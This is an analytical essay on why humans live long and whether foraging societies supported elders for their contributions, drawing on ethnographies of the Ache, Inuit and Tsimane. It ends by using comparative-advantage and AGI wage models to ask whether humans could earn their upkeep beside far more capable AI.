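Pupils learn more when teachers are 40 than when they are 65, because more people live to 40. But a 40-year-old gives up so much food by teaching that only teaching at 65 produces a net gain. If teaching reduced the teacher's production by just 1 percent, both would produce a net gain, and the gain would be larger at 40 (160 calories) than at 65 (96 calories). Older teachers therefore have the advantage when teaching takes a lot of time. They also have it when a task depends more on skill than on strength.

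Gurven and colleagues found that, under a broad range of conditions, the best arrangement often involves teachers past childbearing age. The same reasoning favors young teachers who produce little, even if they are less skilled, so it can also explain why children learn so much from other children.

The model is a better guide to when people should teach than to whether a particular elder is worth feeding. It places less value on old teachers because people have a low chance of reaching 65, but that chance no longer matters for someone who is already 65, so a living elder is more valuable than the model suggests. But the model counts only the food he gives up by teaching. If he eats more than he produces, others also have to make up the difference, and the model does not assess whether his teaching is worth that.

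The model also assumes that everyone can eventually reach full skill, so a teacher can help people reach it sooner but cannot raise their final level. If the average hunter is already close to his peak at 18, as Koster and colleagues found, he may have little learning left for a teacher to speed up. But knowledge that nobody could work out alone, such as a family history or the location of a distant spring, could be lost for good if nobody passed it on.

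### What teaching might add to population growth

Davison and Gurven used the teaching model to estimate how much instruction could add to a group's growth. In their example, children receive ten years of instruction from age 10 and learn twice as fast during that time. This raises the group's annual growth from 1 percent to 1.06 percent if extra food has a weak effect on births and deaths, and to 1.12 percent if the effect is strong.

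These differences are small in any one year but add up. After a century, a group of 1,000 people would have grown to about 2,705 without teaching and to 2,870 or 3,046 with it.

However, the estimate assumes the same close kinship and perfect cooperation as Davison and Gurven's highest estimate for food, and that teachers give up only 1 percent of their food production. With the kinship and cooperation in their lower estimate, the gain would be a fifth as large, and growth would rise to only about 1.01 or 1.02 percent. Old teachers also have the least advantage when teaching reduces food production so little. The best teachers in this example may well be middle-aged, so the whole gain should not count as a benefit of keeping people alive past 60.

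The doubling of learning speed is an assumption too, and it may be too generous for skills that children pick up by watching and practicing. But the estimate could also be too low, because it counts only the extra food that better-taught foragers produce and leaves out lessons that save lives more directly, such as how to avoid a jaguar or treat a snakebite.

### Does elders' knowledge save lives?

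None of these studies compares child survival in camps with and without a knowledgeable elder. Researchers would need many camps to make this comparison, because useful information spreads through a whole camp, as knowledge of the tides does on Pemba. They would also have to separate the effect of an elder's knowledge from the effects of the food and childcare the elder provides. A camp where people live to 75 may also be a healthier place for children.

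The 2018 storytelling study cites indirect genetic evidence from Schwarz and colleagues, who found signs of selection against mental decline after the childbearing years. If this selection occurred, people probably did something useful with their minds at those ages, though not necessarily teaching.

### When others can learn it elsewhere

Knowledge also loses value when people can get it from another source or no longer need it. Before schools and radios reached the Tsimane in the second half of the twentieth century, local experts, including shamans, did the educating and entertaining. Shamans have now almost disappeared. Young adults, especially men in their 20s, were learning traditional stories at a rate 80 percent lower than people of the same age 33 years earlier. Some of the difference in story knowledge between old and young therefore probably comes from when they grew up, and today's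 young adults may never know as many stories as their grandparents.

Pottery, bark cloth and woven hats are also becoming rarer. As fewer young people learn to make pots, an old potter becomes harder to replace, but her skill is worth less once families can buy pots from traders. Schniter and colleagues found that people of the learner's own generation gave 32 percent of the reported help with newer skills, such as finding work with loggers or collecting government payments, compared with 25 percent for traditional skills. Grandparents gave only 5 percent of the help with newer skills, and those who have never worked for a logging company can teach little about getting hired by one.

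In the 2018 study, however, men with more schooling and better Spanish knew slightly more traditional stories, so schooling does not simply replace what elders know. Schniter and colleagues suggest that this may be because more intelligent men learn more of both kinds of knowledge. Men who lived closer to the market town knew slightly fewer stories.

Writing can preserve a story after everyone who tells it has died. Felipe Mayer and C. Clemente published a version of the Dojity tales in 2000, so Tsimane who can read can now learn how the Pachene salt springs began without hearing the story from a grandfather. But a book cannot adapt a tale to its audience, as Tsimane storytellers do. Experienced hunters also often add what they know about an animal's smell, food and habits when it appears in a story or song. Much of that knowledge may never have been written down, and people who want it still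 have to ask someone who has hunted the animal.

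## Whether the old are supported because of what they contribute

The theory that long life evolved because older people helped their relatives is about which genes spread over thousands of generations, so it does not explain why a particular man gives his mother meat. A woman who inherits genes for slower aging may live to 80, years after she becomes too weak to dig for food. Her son may feed her because he loves her or because his neighbors would despise him if he stopped, or he may not feed her at all. Elders' help could therefore explain why people live long even if nobody feeds elders in return for it.

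In *Aging in Primitive Societies*, Simmons accepts that parents' care for young children may be partly inborn, but he sees no evidence that children's care for aged parents is. He thinks people have to learn to look after the old, and that a society can lose the habit.

### What each explanation predicts

People might support an elder for at least five reasons. The clearest difference between them is in what we would expect to happen once the elder can no longer contribute.

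| Reason for support | When the elder stops contributing | Elders who should fare best |
|---|---|---|
| Current value | Support ends | Those who still work, teach or mind children |
| Repayment of past help | Support continues for those who gave | Those who were most generous |
| Kinship and affection | Support continues if close kin are nearby | Those with children and other close relatives |
| A general norm | Support continues for everyone | None in particular |
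| Control | Support lasts as long as the control does | Those who hold land or herds, arrange marriages or lead rituals |

The possible reasons for supporting the old can be compared using two hypothetical women of 75 who can no longer walk. One fed the camp generously for decades and has no living relatives. The other gave little but has three daughters nearby. If people feed only those who currently contribute, neither woman gets food. If they return past help, they feed the generous woman, and if they act from kinship, they feed the mother of three. If they follow a general norm of supporting the old, they feed both. If the generous woman also decides whom the camp's young men may marry, people have a further reason to feed her, but only as long as they accept her decisions.

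Most of the evidence is much less precise than this. It consists largely of short descriptions of a people's customs, which seldom mention how generous an abandoned man had been or whether he had children.

Hunger also makes the explanations harder to tell apart. A woman who has enough food for two people but four to feed may give her mother nothing, however much she loves her. People who abandon an elder in a famine may have fed her for years when she could do nothing for them. How people treat a helpless elder in an ordinary year is the better test.

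### Intact and decrepit elders

The anthropologist Anthony Glascock, working partly with Susan Feinman, compared reports on how societies around the world treat old people. According to Sokolovsky's *Status of Older People*, Glascock found that about a fifth of the societies killed some of their old people and that 84 percent treated them in some unsupportive way. Sokolovsky does not give the number of societies, so it is hard to judge how precise these percentages are.

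Few societies treated all old people alike. Many supported some elders and hastened the deaths of others. Much depended on whether the person was intact, meaning still fully able to function, or decrepit, meaning no longer able to work or look after themselves. Killing and abandonment mainly affected the decrepit. Glascock and Feinman found that people usually began to count as old when their social or economic role changed, often in their 40s or earlier, so most people considered old were still intact.

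Other counts of killing differ a good deal. Simmons found reports of customary violent death for the aged among nearly a third of 71 peoples. The Union of International Associations cites a comparison of some 95 societies in which 13 (14 percent) killed infirm old people and 9 (9 percent) abandoned or exposed them. The three counts used different samples and definitions, and all include farmers and herders as well as foragers. They also count societies rather than people, so a society that killed one old person in fifty counts the same as one that killed half.

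The contrast between intact and decrepit elders is what we would expect if people supported the old for what they currently contribute. But decrepit elders also need more help, so relatives may be responding to the extra work and not to the lost contribution. Suppose two adults have to carry an old woman when the camp moves, and each loses four hours of foraging. At 729 calories an hour, the average return for hunter-gatherers, the camp loses about 5,800 calories per move, three times what she eats in a day. A camp that moves every day would lose that much daily, while one that moves every three weeks would lose an average of under 280 calories a day. The second camp could keep her much longer even if people in both felt the same about her.

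Shalinsky and Glascock, in *Killing infants and the aged in nonindustrial societies*, provide some evidence against the idea that people support the old only in return for what they contribute. They argue that people occasionally killed the decrepit when the environment or the economy worsened, after coming to see them as outsiders who were no longer complete social persons. If support depended only on contributions, people could stop giving it when the contributions stopped. They would need to see an old person as an outsider first only if they believed they owed support to every full member of the group, which suggests a general norm that doesn't cover everyone. But relatives might also have described the dead in these terms afterward, to justify killing them.

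### Do elders who contribute more get better treatment?

In 1945, Simmons published a comparison of the same 71 peoples. Baker and Jacobsen (2024), in *Cultural Transmission, Property Rights, and Treatment of the Elderly*, combined his ratings into indices and calculated how strongly each correlated with good treatment, which they defined as respect, distinction and family support.

| Feature of the society | Correlation with good treatment of elders |
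|---|---|
| Elders give knowledge and advice | 0.43 |
| Elders produce, trade, mind children or do household work | 0.38 |
| Elders hold offices such as chief or judge | 0.36 |
| Elders perform marriages, initiations, funerals and other rites | 0.21 |
| The society has property rights, trade and money | 0.05 |

Only the top three of the five correlations are statistically significant. The correlation of 0.43 is moderate and means that differences in elders' advice account for about 18 percent of the variation in how well societies treated them. The rest has other causes or comes from gaps and errors in the ratings.

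The correlations do not show what happens to an individual who stops contributing. Suppose that in one society most elders give useful advice, and custom requires people to feed everyone over 60, including those who can no longer speak. In another, elders give little advice and people neglect them. Advice and good treatment are perfectly correlated across the two societies, but no elder in either loses support because they stop giving advice.

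Good treatment could also help old people contribute. A well-fed man can work and advise for longer than a hungry one, and relatives who want to keep him can find him something to do. Simmons describes a Chippewa family in North America who slept while an old man kept watch and fed the fire. Old people among the Polar Inuit of Greenland went to the cliffs each summer to help store bird meat for the winter, and Inca law required old people unfit for other work to frighten birds from the fields. The Inca are unlikely to have fed their old people because they needed this work done. Simmons found such light jobs more often among settled farmers and herders than among foragers, so a person's usefulness depended on the society as well as on their disabilities.

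Baker and Jacobsen also offer a model of how a norm of supporting the old could last. In the model, people live through youth, middle age and old age, and make decisions only in middle age. A middle-aged parent can spend resources on teaching a child to value giving to the old. When the child reaches middle age, the child supports the parent in proportion to that effort, even if the parent does nothing useful in old age.

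The model is mathematically equivalent to one in which old people provide cultural goods, such as songs or rites, and younger people support them in return. A researcher who sees a man feed his aged father therefore cannot tell from this alone whether he is giving food in exchange for his father's stories or doing what his father taught him to do. The two motives would lead to different behavior if the father lost his memory, because he would have no more stories to give but his son would still have been brought up to feed him. In Simmons's data, societies that taught children favorable beliefs about old people tended to treat old people better, with a correlation of 0.45.

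### Property, ritual and secrets

An elder who controls something that younger people want may not need to contribute anything. The anthropologists Pamela Amoss and Stevan Harrell proposed in 1981 that old people's position depends on what they contribute, minus what it takes to support them, and on how far they control valuable resources. Sokolovsky notes that nobody had tested this formula on a large sample of societies, though many researchers had studied old people's control of resources.

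Property is the clearest example. Simmons argues that it protects the old because enforcing property rights depends little on the owner's strength. If others in the community will punish anyone who takes an old man's cattle, he can still decide which son inherits them even when he is too weak to walk. Marriage could also protect old men. In many of the societies Simmons studied, they could marry younger women, who then did much of the household's work. Old women had far fewer chances to marry younger men.

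Most foragers own little that lasts, so their old people rely more on food rules and ritual for support. Baker and Jacobsen describe several rules that reserved foods for the old. The !Kung believed elders had powers that let them eat foods too dangerous for the young, such as ostrich eggs. The Chukchi of Siberia held that reindeer milk harmed young people. Old people could also sell what they knew. Elderly Navajo received payment for teaching magic songs and charms, and Pomo medicine men in California charged fees for performing rites.

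These rules give old people only limited help. A taboo on ostrich eggs leaves more eggs for an old man, but someone still has to find them and bring them to him. A healer can sell rites only as long as he can perform them. This kind of control, unlike ownership of a herd, tends to disappear with the person's own abilities.

How well old people are treated seems to depend partly on what kind of control they have. Citing the anthropologist Philip Silverman, Sokolovsky reports that old people were treated better where they ran community affairs or gave advice. Supernatural powers, especially the power to transform things, could put them in danger. He gives the example of Europe's witch trials, in which most of the people burned were middle-aged or older women. Baker and Jacobsen emphasize that elders believed to have magic were respected as well as feared. Both could be true of the same person,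 since neighbors may defer to an old woman who can supposedly cure disease, then blame her when several children fall ill.

Among the Samburu, cattle herders in Kenya, control over people and property supports certain men at certain ages but offers little to a frail widow. Senior men control large households and herds, and can call on their ancestors to curse young people who misbehave. But Sokolovsky notes that in societies of this kind, men in their 50s and early 60s often hold more power than the oldest men. Samburu widows are not allowed to remarry, and they suffer materially and socially.

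In Simmons's data, openness to property and trade had almost no correlation with good treatment of the old, although he called property rights "lifesavers for the aged". His claim may still hold for individual owners. Where old people can own herds, owners may do better than they would in a camp that shares its food, while those without herds may do worse, and the two effects could cancel out in the society's average.

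### The Ache: killing and exile

The Ache of Paraguay provide some of the strongest evidence that old people can lose support when they are no longer useful. The BBC's *What happens when we're too old to be 'useful'?* quotes an Ache man who told Kim Hill and Magdalena Hurtado, "I customarily killed old women." He explained that grandmothers helped with chores and looked after children, but that people could not be sentimental about them once they were too old to be useful. The usual method was a blow to the head with an axe. The Ache instead sent old men away and told them never to come back.

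The man's own explanation is close to the current-value view, and the fate of the old men is evidence against the repayment view. Kaplan and colleagues' figures imply that an average Ache man produced about 21.6 million calories more than he ate over his adult life. Suppose a helpless old man eats 1,900 calories and takes up an hour of someone else's foraging time each day. Supporting him for two years would take about 1.9 million calories, or 9 percent of the surplus he had given to others. Even if the true surplus were half as large, it would have covered his support several times over, yet the camp sent him away.

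Repayment did seem to matter when an Ache man was sick or injured, since those who had shared generously received more help. The sick may be treated differently from the old because a sick man of 35 will probably hunt again, so helping him keeps up an exchange that benefits both sides. An old man who can no longer walk can offer nothing beyond what he has already given.

Moving camp probably made the Ache harsher than they would otherwise have been. In UCLA's *Scholar Intrigued by How Societies Treat Their Elderly*, the geographer Jared Diamond argues that healthy adults in nomadic groups have to choose between leaving the old behind and carrying them as well as children, weapons and supplies. Warfare with Paraguayan colonists was also the leading cause of death among the Ache in every age group past infancy, and a band that might have to flee could not easily take an old man who had trouble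 walking.

The man's testimony is good evidence that the practice existed, since he was describing what he himself had done. It does not show how long people had cared for the women before he killed them, or how many Ache died of old age among their families. None of this evidence shows how many old Ache were killed by their own people.

### Inuit accounts

Reports of old people being left to die or helped to kill themselves are especially common from the Arctic, where older sources call the Inuit "Eskimos". The Ethics of Suicide Digital Archive's *Eskimo of Baffin Island* describes a woman in her 80s, Seorapik, who had to stay in the deserted village when the others went inland to hunt deer. Everyone had to carry a pack across rivers, hills and valleys. She had managed the journey the year before, but could no longer carry her load or keep up.

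The account suggests that the group had supported her for as long as she could travel. When they left her, she could no longer follow them, but she may still have been useful. An 80-year-old who sews well may contribute more than she eats and still be unable to cross a range of hills. The author also writes that she was to wait for the group to return, so the others may have hoped to find her alive.

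Other accounts describe old people choosing to die. In Rasmussen's *Netsilik Eskimo* (1931), a Netsilik speaker explains that old people who could do no more hastened their own deaths, partly to spare their closest relatives trouble. The relatives often prepared the hanging. Birket-Smith's *Caribou Eskimo* describes a similar custom farther south between 1921 and 1924, and calls helping a parent die the duty of devoted children. Birket-Smith also observed that older men's opinions carried the most weight, but only while the men were still strong.

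Some societies treated helping a parent to die as an act of devotion, which would be odd if they fed their elders only in exchange for work. Simmons cites an account of the Labrador Inuit, who treated old people with great respect but killed them when life became a burden, usually because the old person wished it. The Inuit in this account believed that people who died voluntarily went to a higher place near the northern lights. In some societies, elders insisted on choosing the time, the method and the favorite child who would kill them, and sometimes defended the custom when their relatives wanted to give it up.

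An old man who asks to die is not always choosing freely. If he knows that his grandchildren are hungry and that everyone admires those who choose death, he may ask because he has no acceptable alternative. Simmons found reports of any special honor in only about half the societies that killed the aged, so in the others the old may have had less say.

Some abandonment had little to do with food. Nowhere's *Growing Old with the Inuit* retells the American explorer Charles Francis Hall's visit to a dying woman on southern Baffin Island in the early 1860s. The community had sealed her igloo with blocks of snow, but Hall forced his way in and stayed with her until she died. She was already so close to death that leaving her alone could have saved very little food. Birket-Smith writes that the Caribou Inuit sometimes left the sick to die, in some cases because they feared contact with death and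 in others because another person might not survive the burden of supporting them.

Even illness did not always lead to the same outcome. The Ethics of Suicide Digital Archive includes a report of an old woman at Fort Chimo, in northern Quebec, whose one remaining eye was always sore. The people she lived with found this very annoying and proposed to strangle her to end her misery. The next morning the eye was much better, which made her less trouble to live with but no more productive, and they put off the killing.

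### How common was it in the Arctic?

Robert Maxwell, an anthropologist who studied the status of elders, accepts that some inland Inuit groups abandoned the old and sick but, citing 1961 work by Charles Hughes, doubts that the practice was as widespread as people believe. Practices also varied between groups. *Arctic Cultures*, in The Ethics of Suicide Digital Archive, includes an extract from Diamond Jenness's work on the Copper Inuit between 1913 and 1918 under the heading "Suicide as Rare". It also records a belief from Cumberland Sound, on Baffin Island, that people who kill themselves go to a place of permanent darkness, which would hardly encourage the old to choose death. The Labrador Inuit, by contrast, thought that choosing death would earn the old a place near the northern lights.

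Another reason for caution is that Birket-Smith and Rasmussen collected the best-known accounts in the middle of a famine. According to Nunatsiaq News, a newspaper in the Canadian Arctic, it was the worst famine among the inland Inuit, beginning around 1916 and lasting for a decade. One group, the Harvaqtuurmiut, fell from 186 people in 1918 to 74 four years later. The accounts may accurately describe what people did when almost everyone was in danger of starving, but they are weak evidence of what the same people did when caribou were plentiful.

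Simmons thinks such customs began in dire need but sometimes lasted long after conditions improved, because beliefs and ceremonies had grown up around them. If he is right, a report of killing in a well-fed society does not show that people were weighing an elder's contribution against what it took to support them. They may have been following a custom whose original purpose no longer applied.

### Elders whom people kept

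By contrast, *The Old People Give You Life* (Biesele and Howell, 1981) describes !Kung elders who are often healthy and active. People value them for their knowledge of plants and animals, for knowing how to keep sharing going, and for preventing quarrels over resources. They are particularly loving toward their grandchildren, whom they teach.

This fits supporting elders in return for what they currently contribute at least as well as it fits kindness, since these elders were plainly useful. It does not show what would happen to a woman who could no longer speak or recognize her grandchildren. A later change in the Kalahari seems a better test. *Aging and the Elderly*, a sociology textbook chapter, reports that older San, the wider group that includes the !Kung, lost status and respect as their people moved from foraging to farming and herding. The chapter suggests that others may no longer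 have needed the elders' knowledge. But inequality grew and sharing declined over the same period, so old people might have lost respect because their knowledge had become less useful or because everyone had become less generous.

The Hiwi of Venezuela are harder to reconcile with the idea that old people are fed in return for what they contribute. The oldest people observed in *High adult mortality among Hiwi hunter-gatherers* (Hill, Hurtado and Walker 2007) were a man of 74 and two women aged 81 and 82. The Hiwi often complained of hunger at the time, and many were malnourished. Hiwi women of all ages probably ate more food than they produced, so others were almost certainly feeding the two women. The women may have given something in return by preparing food or watching children, and the Hiwi then had permanent camps, so nobody had to carry them far. Still, women in their 80s are unlikely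 to have done enough work to make up for everything they ate.

The Tsimane of Bolivia also gave mothers over 60 much more food than those women gave to close relatives. Tsimane over 60 often helped in other ways, such as when someone fell ill or relatives quarreled, so the food may have been given partly in return for that help. Gurven and colleagues suspect that such work makes up for falling food production for perhaps another decade. They expect an elder's total value to fall quickly by the 70s and support for people in their 80s to be rare, with killing or suicide once frail elders take more from kin than they contribute. They base this prediction on the theory that support follows value, and they did not test it with their Tsimane records. The two Hiwi women are a small piece of evidence against it.

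In some societies, adults chewed food for parents who had lost their teeth, according to the BBC. This could have been part of an exchange, since a toothless man might still make good arrows, but people seem unlikely to take that much trouble every day for a worker they plan to abandon once he can no longer use his hands.

### Problems with the evidence

Many reports describe a custom rather than a particular event. A Netsilik speaker who explains that old people hasten their own deaths when they can do no more may have seen this happen five times or heard of it once. People also describe customs as stricter than they are. A man might say his people never marry cousins, for example, when several of his neighbors have done so.

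Outsiders wrote most of the older accounts and chose what to record. A missionary had more reason to report that a people strangled widows than that a daughter brought her mother soup every evening. Sokolovsky describes much of the material from before the 1970s as short and enigmatic, and he finds serious flaws in the methods of Simmons's book. If a report does not mention killing, a researcher cannot tell whether it did not happen or the visitor did not ask about it.

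Hardship also complicates the evidence from well beyond the Arctic. Hill and colleagues note that the Hiwi had lost much of their land by the time of the study, and that ranchers had massacred 16 men, women and children in 1968. Many other foragers had also lost their best land. The evidence may therefore overstate how often foragers abandoned the old in better times. It may instead understate it, because some groups had by then settled near missions or on reservations, where it was easier to keep a frail parent and riskier to kill one.

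Counts of societies also overstate the amount of independent evidence. Suppose a sample contains ten peoples who abandoned their old, but six are Arctic neighbors who learned the custom from one another. Those ten peoples amount to about five independent cases. The large comparisons probably also drew on many of the same ethnographies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

### How long payment for value holds

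The evidence on elders who are still capable is consistent with the idea that people support them for what they contribute now, but it also fits the other explanations. If a woman of 65 digs roots, advises her daughters and fed half the camp when they were children, people have several reasons to support her, and we cannot tell from her good treatment which one matters most.

The idea that old people are supported in return for what they contribute best explains the treatment of decrepit elders in mobile groups and in times of hunger. It fits the Ache case most closely, because the man who did the killing gave uselessness as the reason. Even there, the killing may have depended on whether an old person could still walk with the band. In settled camps, and where food was less scarce, some people clearly kept feeding elders who could not have earned it. Close kin probably did most of this,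 since they give most of the help in other emergencies, but having children did not guarantee support. Among the Caribou Inuit, children had a duty to help a parent who chose to die.

A general norm of supporting the old, whatever they contribute, has the least direct support. Ethnographic accounts describe hardly any decrepit people without relatives, property or a record of generosity whom others fed for years, and such cases would be the best evidence for the norm. These people may have died quickly, or nobody may have thought to write about them.

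Whatever the motive, support for the decrepit seldom lasted long. Simmons found that peoples all over the world recognized a last stage of life, with names such as the "sleeping period", in which a person was only a burden. Before modern times, few people reached this stage, and almost none lived long in it, even with help. A family that fed a helpless grandfather until he died might have done so for one winter. Simmons thought the question of supporting such people had become far more serious in his own time, when medicine could keep them alive for years.

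## Whether humans could earn their upkeep beside far more capable AI

An old forager's remaining contribution can be compared with her upkeep, and a similar comparison applies to people living beside AI systems that are better at every kind of work. These people can still sell something, but they need food, land and energy to stay alive.

A camp also had reason to feed an elder because it could not easily replace her and because the people who fed her were often relatives. Neither reason carries over easily to people living beside far more capable AI.

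| | An old forager beside able adults | A person beside far more capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in ability | Fairly small: a hunter of 56 is about as skilled as one of 18 | No known upper limit |
| Upkeep | About the same as an able adult's | Possibly far more than AI needs for the same work |
| Replacement | Raising another adult takes nearly 20 years | Copying an AI system takes only chips and energy |
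| Shared stake | Common genes, grandchildren, affection | No kinship; at most a concern for people that developers have trained in |

The most important difference is probably how easily workers can be replaced. The old man whose arrows let other hunters bring in an extra 600 calories an hour is useful because the strong men have limited time and do better to spend it hunting. But suppose the camp could copy its best hunter overnight, and the copy made arrows twice as fast as the old man and ate the same amount. The camp would then get more by feeding the copy, even though the old man was no weaker than before.

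Kinship might still protect an older forager, but AI systems share no genes with people, so Hamilton's rule gives no reason to expect help from them. Something else would have to replace kinship, such as training that makes AI systems care about people, or laws they have reasons to obey.

### Comparative advantage and upkeep

The usual reason to expect that people could still find work beside far more capable AI is comparative advantage, an idea that goes back to the economist David Ricardo. Someone has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less to do it than others would, even if they are worse at it. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, give the example of Alice, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour. She could prepare her tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees. She pays Betty $300 to do it instead, although Betty takes twice as long.

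Now suppose that an hour of AI work uses 10 units of energy and produces either 100 units of task A or 20 of task B. A person produces 1 unit of either in an hour and needs 2 units of energy in upkeep for every hour worked. The AI is much better at both tasks, but it gives up five units of A to produce one of B, while the person gives up only one, so the person has a comparative advantage in B.

If anyone can run another copy of the AI for the energy it uses, competition pushes the price of one unit of B down to 0.5 units of energy, because the AI uses 10 units of energy to produce 20 units of B. The person can earn 0.5 units of energy an hour by doing B, or 0.1 by doing A. Doing B and trading is better than doing A or nothing, as Ricardo's argument predicts. But upkeep is 2 units an hour, so the person falls short by 1.5 units for every hour worked.

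Comparative advantage explains why both sides gain from trade, but it does not guarantee that the weaker side earns enough to live on. That depends on how much each side produces per unit of upkeep. The AI gets two units of B from each unit of energy, and the person gets half a unit. Someone who needed only 0.4 units of energy an hour would have a small surplus, despite working 20 times more slowly than the AI.

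Better AI makes the shortfall larger unless it also lowers upkeep. If the AI's output doubles for the same energy, the price of B falls to 0.25 and the person is short by 1.75 an hour. AI might also find ways to grow food or heat homes with half the energy, which would cut upkeep to 1. The person would then be short by 0.75 an hour, still earning only a quarter of what they need.

### If AI is scarce

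Running another copy of the AI also takes chips. If there are too few chips, users will pay more for an hour of AI than the energy for that hour costs, and the price of B will rise as well.

| Price of an hour of AI | Price of one B | Person's earnings per hour | Earnings minus upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (free copying) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 40 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 100 | 5 | 5 | +3 |

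The person breaks even when an hour of AI costs 40 units, four times the energy it uses. These earnings are upper limits that apply if AI still does some of task B. If people supply all the B that anyone wants, the price of B may be lower.

A shortage of chips may not last, though. At a price of 40, the chips' owner keeps 30 units for every hour they run, which is a strong reason to make more. A shortage of energy might last longer, but it would not help the person in the same way. If the dollar price of energy rises tenfold, the price of B and the cost of the person's upkeep both rise tenfold too.

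Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers. It might hire people to maintain its servers, because steering repair robots would take time it could spend on primes. They acknowledge that an AI, unlike Alice, is unlikely to be short of time, since it can copy itself and work in parallel. It would then hire people only if their wages used up fewer resources than another copy would. If server repair were like task B, the AI would use 0.5 units of energy to get one unit of repair from a copy, and 2 to get it from a person paid enough to live on.

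### Economic forecasts for human labor

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, finds a similar limit on wages in a general model of an economy with AGI. He defines AGI as the knowledge of how to do all economically valuable work with enough compute, or processing power. The amount of a given kind of work that gets done is

*X* = *L* + *Q*/*α*

where *L* is human labor, *Q* is the compute used on that work, and *α* is the compute needed to replace one unit of labor. In the long run, a person's wage cannot exceed the value of the compute that would replace them at the hardest task they can do. For example, if replacing an hour of a nurse's work takes 500 units of compute, and each unit adds 6 cents to output, the nurse earns at most $30 an hour.

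Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which does not. Energy production and science are probably bottlenecks, while arts and crafts may be supplementary. He shows that AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, even where people have a comparative advantage. If only people did one kind, its output would stay fixed while everything else grew with compute, and economic growth would stall. People can still do some bottleneck work alongside AI.

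AI may leave some supplementary work entirely to people. Fortune (2026) describes this as an argument that most human work will escape automation because it is not important enough to replace, but the paper says only that much of today's work may never be automated. This is not entirely good news for workers, who keep these jobs in the model because their wages are too low for automation to be worth the compute.

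Labor's share of income falls toward zero as compute grows. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs at most the equivalent of 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that the world's computers might eventually perform 10⁵⁴. Eight billion brains would then account for less than one part in 10²⁶ of total computing power. But he puts today's computers at only about 10²¹ operations a second, the equivalent of a thousand such brains, or a million if a brain performs only 10¹⁵. By this measure compute may stay scarce for some time, although AI need not do a task the way a brain does and could need far less compute.

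Restrepo also concludes that average wages would be higher with AGI than before it. Suppose some workers moved to a zone without AI and produced exactly what they did before AGI. This move could not raise total output in a competitive economy that already produces as much as it can. The workers must therefore have been contributing at least as much in the economy with AI, and in the model their wages equal their contribution.

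This argument assumes that labor and compute are the only scarce resources. Restrepo acknowledges that it fails if land and energy are also scarce, because the zone must then compete with the AI economy for them. He expects AGI to help expand the supply of both, which would limit the harm. But food, housing and heating all depend on land and energy, so the exception applies to the goods people need for their upkeep.

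Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, are less optimistic about wages. In their model, production combines many tasks of differing complexity, and machines can do every task below a complexity threshold that rises over time. Suppose there are three units of machinery for each unit of labor, and both are equally good at the tasks machines can do. As long as machines can do less than three quarters of the tasks, labor is scarce and earns more than machinery. Beyond that point, the remaining tasks can't employ everyone, so some people have to compete directly with machines, and wages fall to what a unit of machinery earns.

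If people build more machines, labor becomes scarce again. With nine units of machinery for each unit of labor, wages hold up until machines can do 90 percent of tasks. Wages therefore depend on how fast machines and other capital accumulate relative to automation. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios for how the two might progress.

| Scenario | What machines take over | What happens to wages |
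|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | A constant share of tasks in each period, but never all of them | They keep rising |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | They collapse as full automation approaches |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | They collapse sooner |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks soon, with a long tail of harder ones left | They collapse, then recover |

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarizes these simulations, stresses that the results depend heavily on how complex human tasks are and how fast AI progresses. Nobody knows either well enough to say which scenario is most likely. If machines remain unable to do some tasks, wages can recover, but once machines can do everything, wages collapse however much people save and invest.

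The two models seem to disagree because they start from different economies. Restrepo's comparison begins with an economy that has no compute, so automation cannot take any away from workers. Korinek and Suh's workers begin with plenty of machines that need people to do the remaining tasks, and full automation lets the machines produce without them. Neither model compares wages with upkeep. Wages could collapse and still leave people with enough to live on if they started out rich and food stayed cheap. Steady wages could also become too low to live on if land and energy became much more expensive.

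### Work that buyers want from people

A person can earn more than a replacement would cost if buyers do not accept the replacement. Suppose some buyers will pay 3 units of energy for a B made by a person, although an identical one from an AI costs 0.5. The person then has a surplus of 1 unit an hour, however good AI becomes.

Chess is an encouraging example, because people still pay to watch humans play each other even though computers have long been far stronger than any human player. Korinek and Suh note that society might choose not to replace priests, judges and lawmakers. They call such work "nostalgic jobs" and find that, with enough of them, wages can keep growing even when machines could do everything. Slowing automation could also raise wages, but the economy would give up a growing share of its output.

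Restrepo is more doubtful that people will insist on a human. He asks readers to imagine an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, is always available and never tires. He also doubts that parents would keep a sick child from a much better AI doctor because it lacks a human touch. His argument seems right for medicine, where patients mainly want to get well, but it is less convincing for a wedding, a football match or a visit from a friend, where having a person there is part of what people want.

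In late 2026, customers still pay for much human work because machines cannot yet do it well. AI agents now do a good deal of the programming that companies used to pay skilled people for. Salib and Goldstein note that people are still far better than AI at most tasks that involve handling complicated objects, such as folding laundry, but they do not expect this advantage to last very long.

If only humans prefer human work, even a strong preference does not cover their upkeep. Suppose a village of 100 people pay one another 3 units an hour for songs and haircuts. Each person earns 3 and spends 3, but the village still needs 200 units of energy an hour. It must own an energy source, receive energy as a gift, or sell something to outsiders. Salib and Goldstein speculate that AI systems trained on human writing might also come to prefer that humans do certain tasks. The village could then sell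 to those systems, but people would depend on a preference that later AI systems might not share.

### Ants and horses

In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin suggest that Restrepo's model could be seen as a formal version of the argument that advanced AI might still find useful exchanges with humans. That argument is a reply to the common claim that AI would no more trade with humans than humans trade with ants.

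In *We don't trade with ants*, Grace (2023) argues that ants could do plenty of useful work for people, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, guarding crops against other insects or looking for leaks inside walls. She estimates that a colony of a million ants eats 2 kilograms of food a day, about $3 worth if the food is sugar. For $5 a day, the colony could probably sweep the floor of a small cafeteria. We do not hire ants, she says, because we cannot tell them what we want or what we would pay. AI can talk to people, so it would not face this obstacle.

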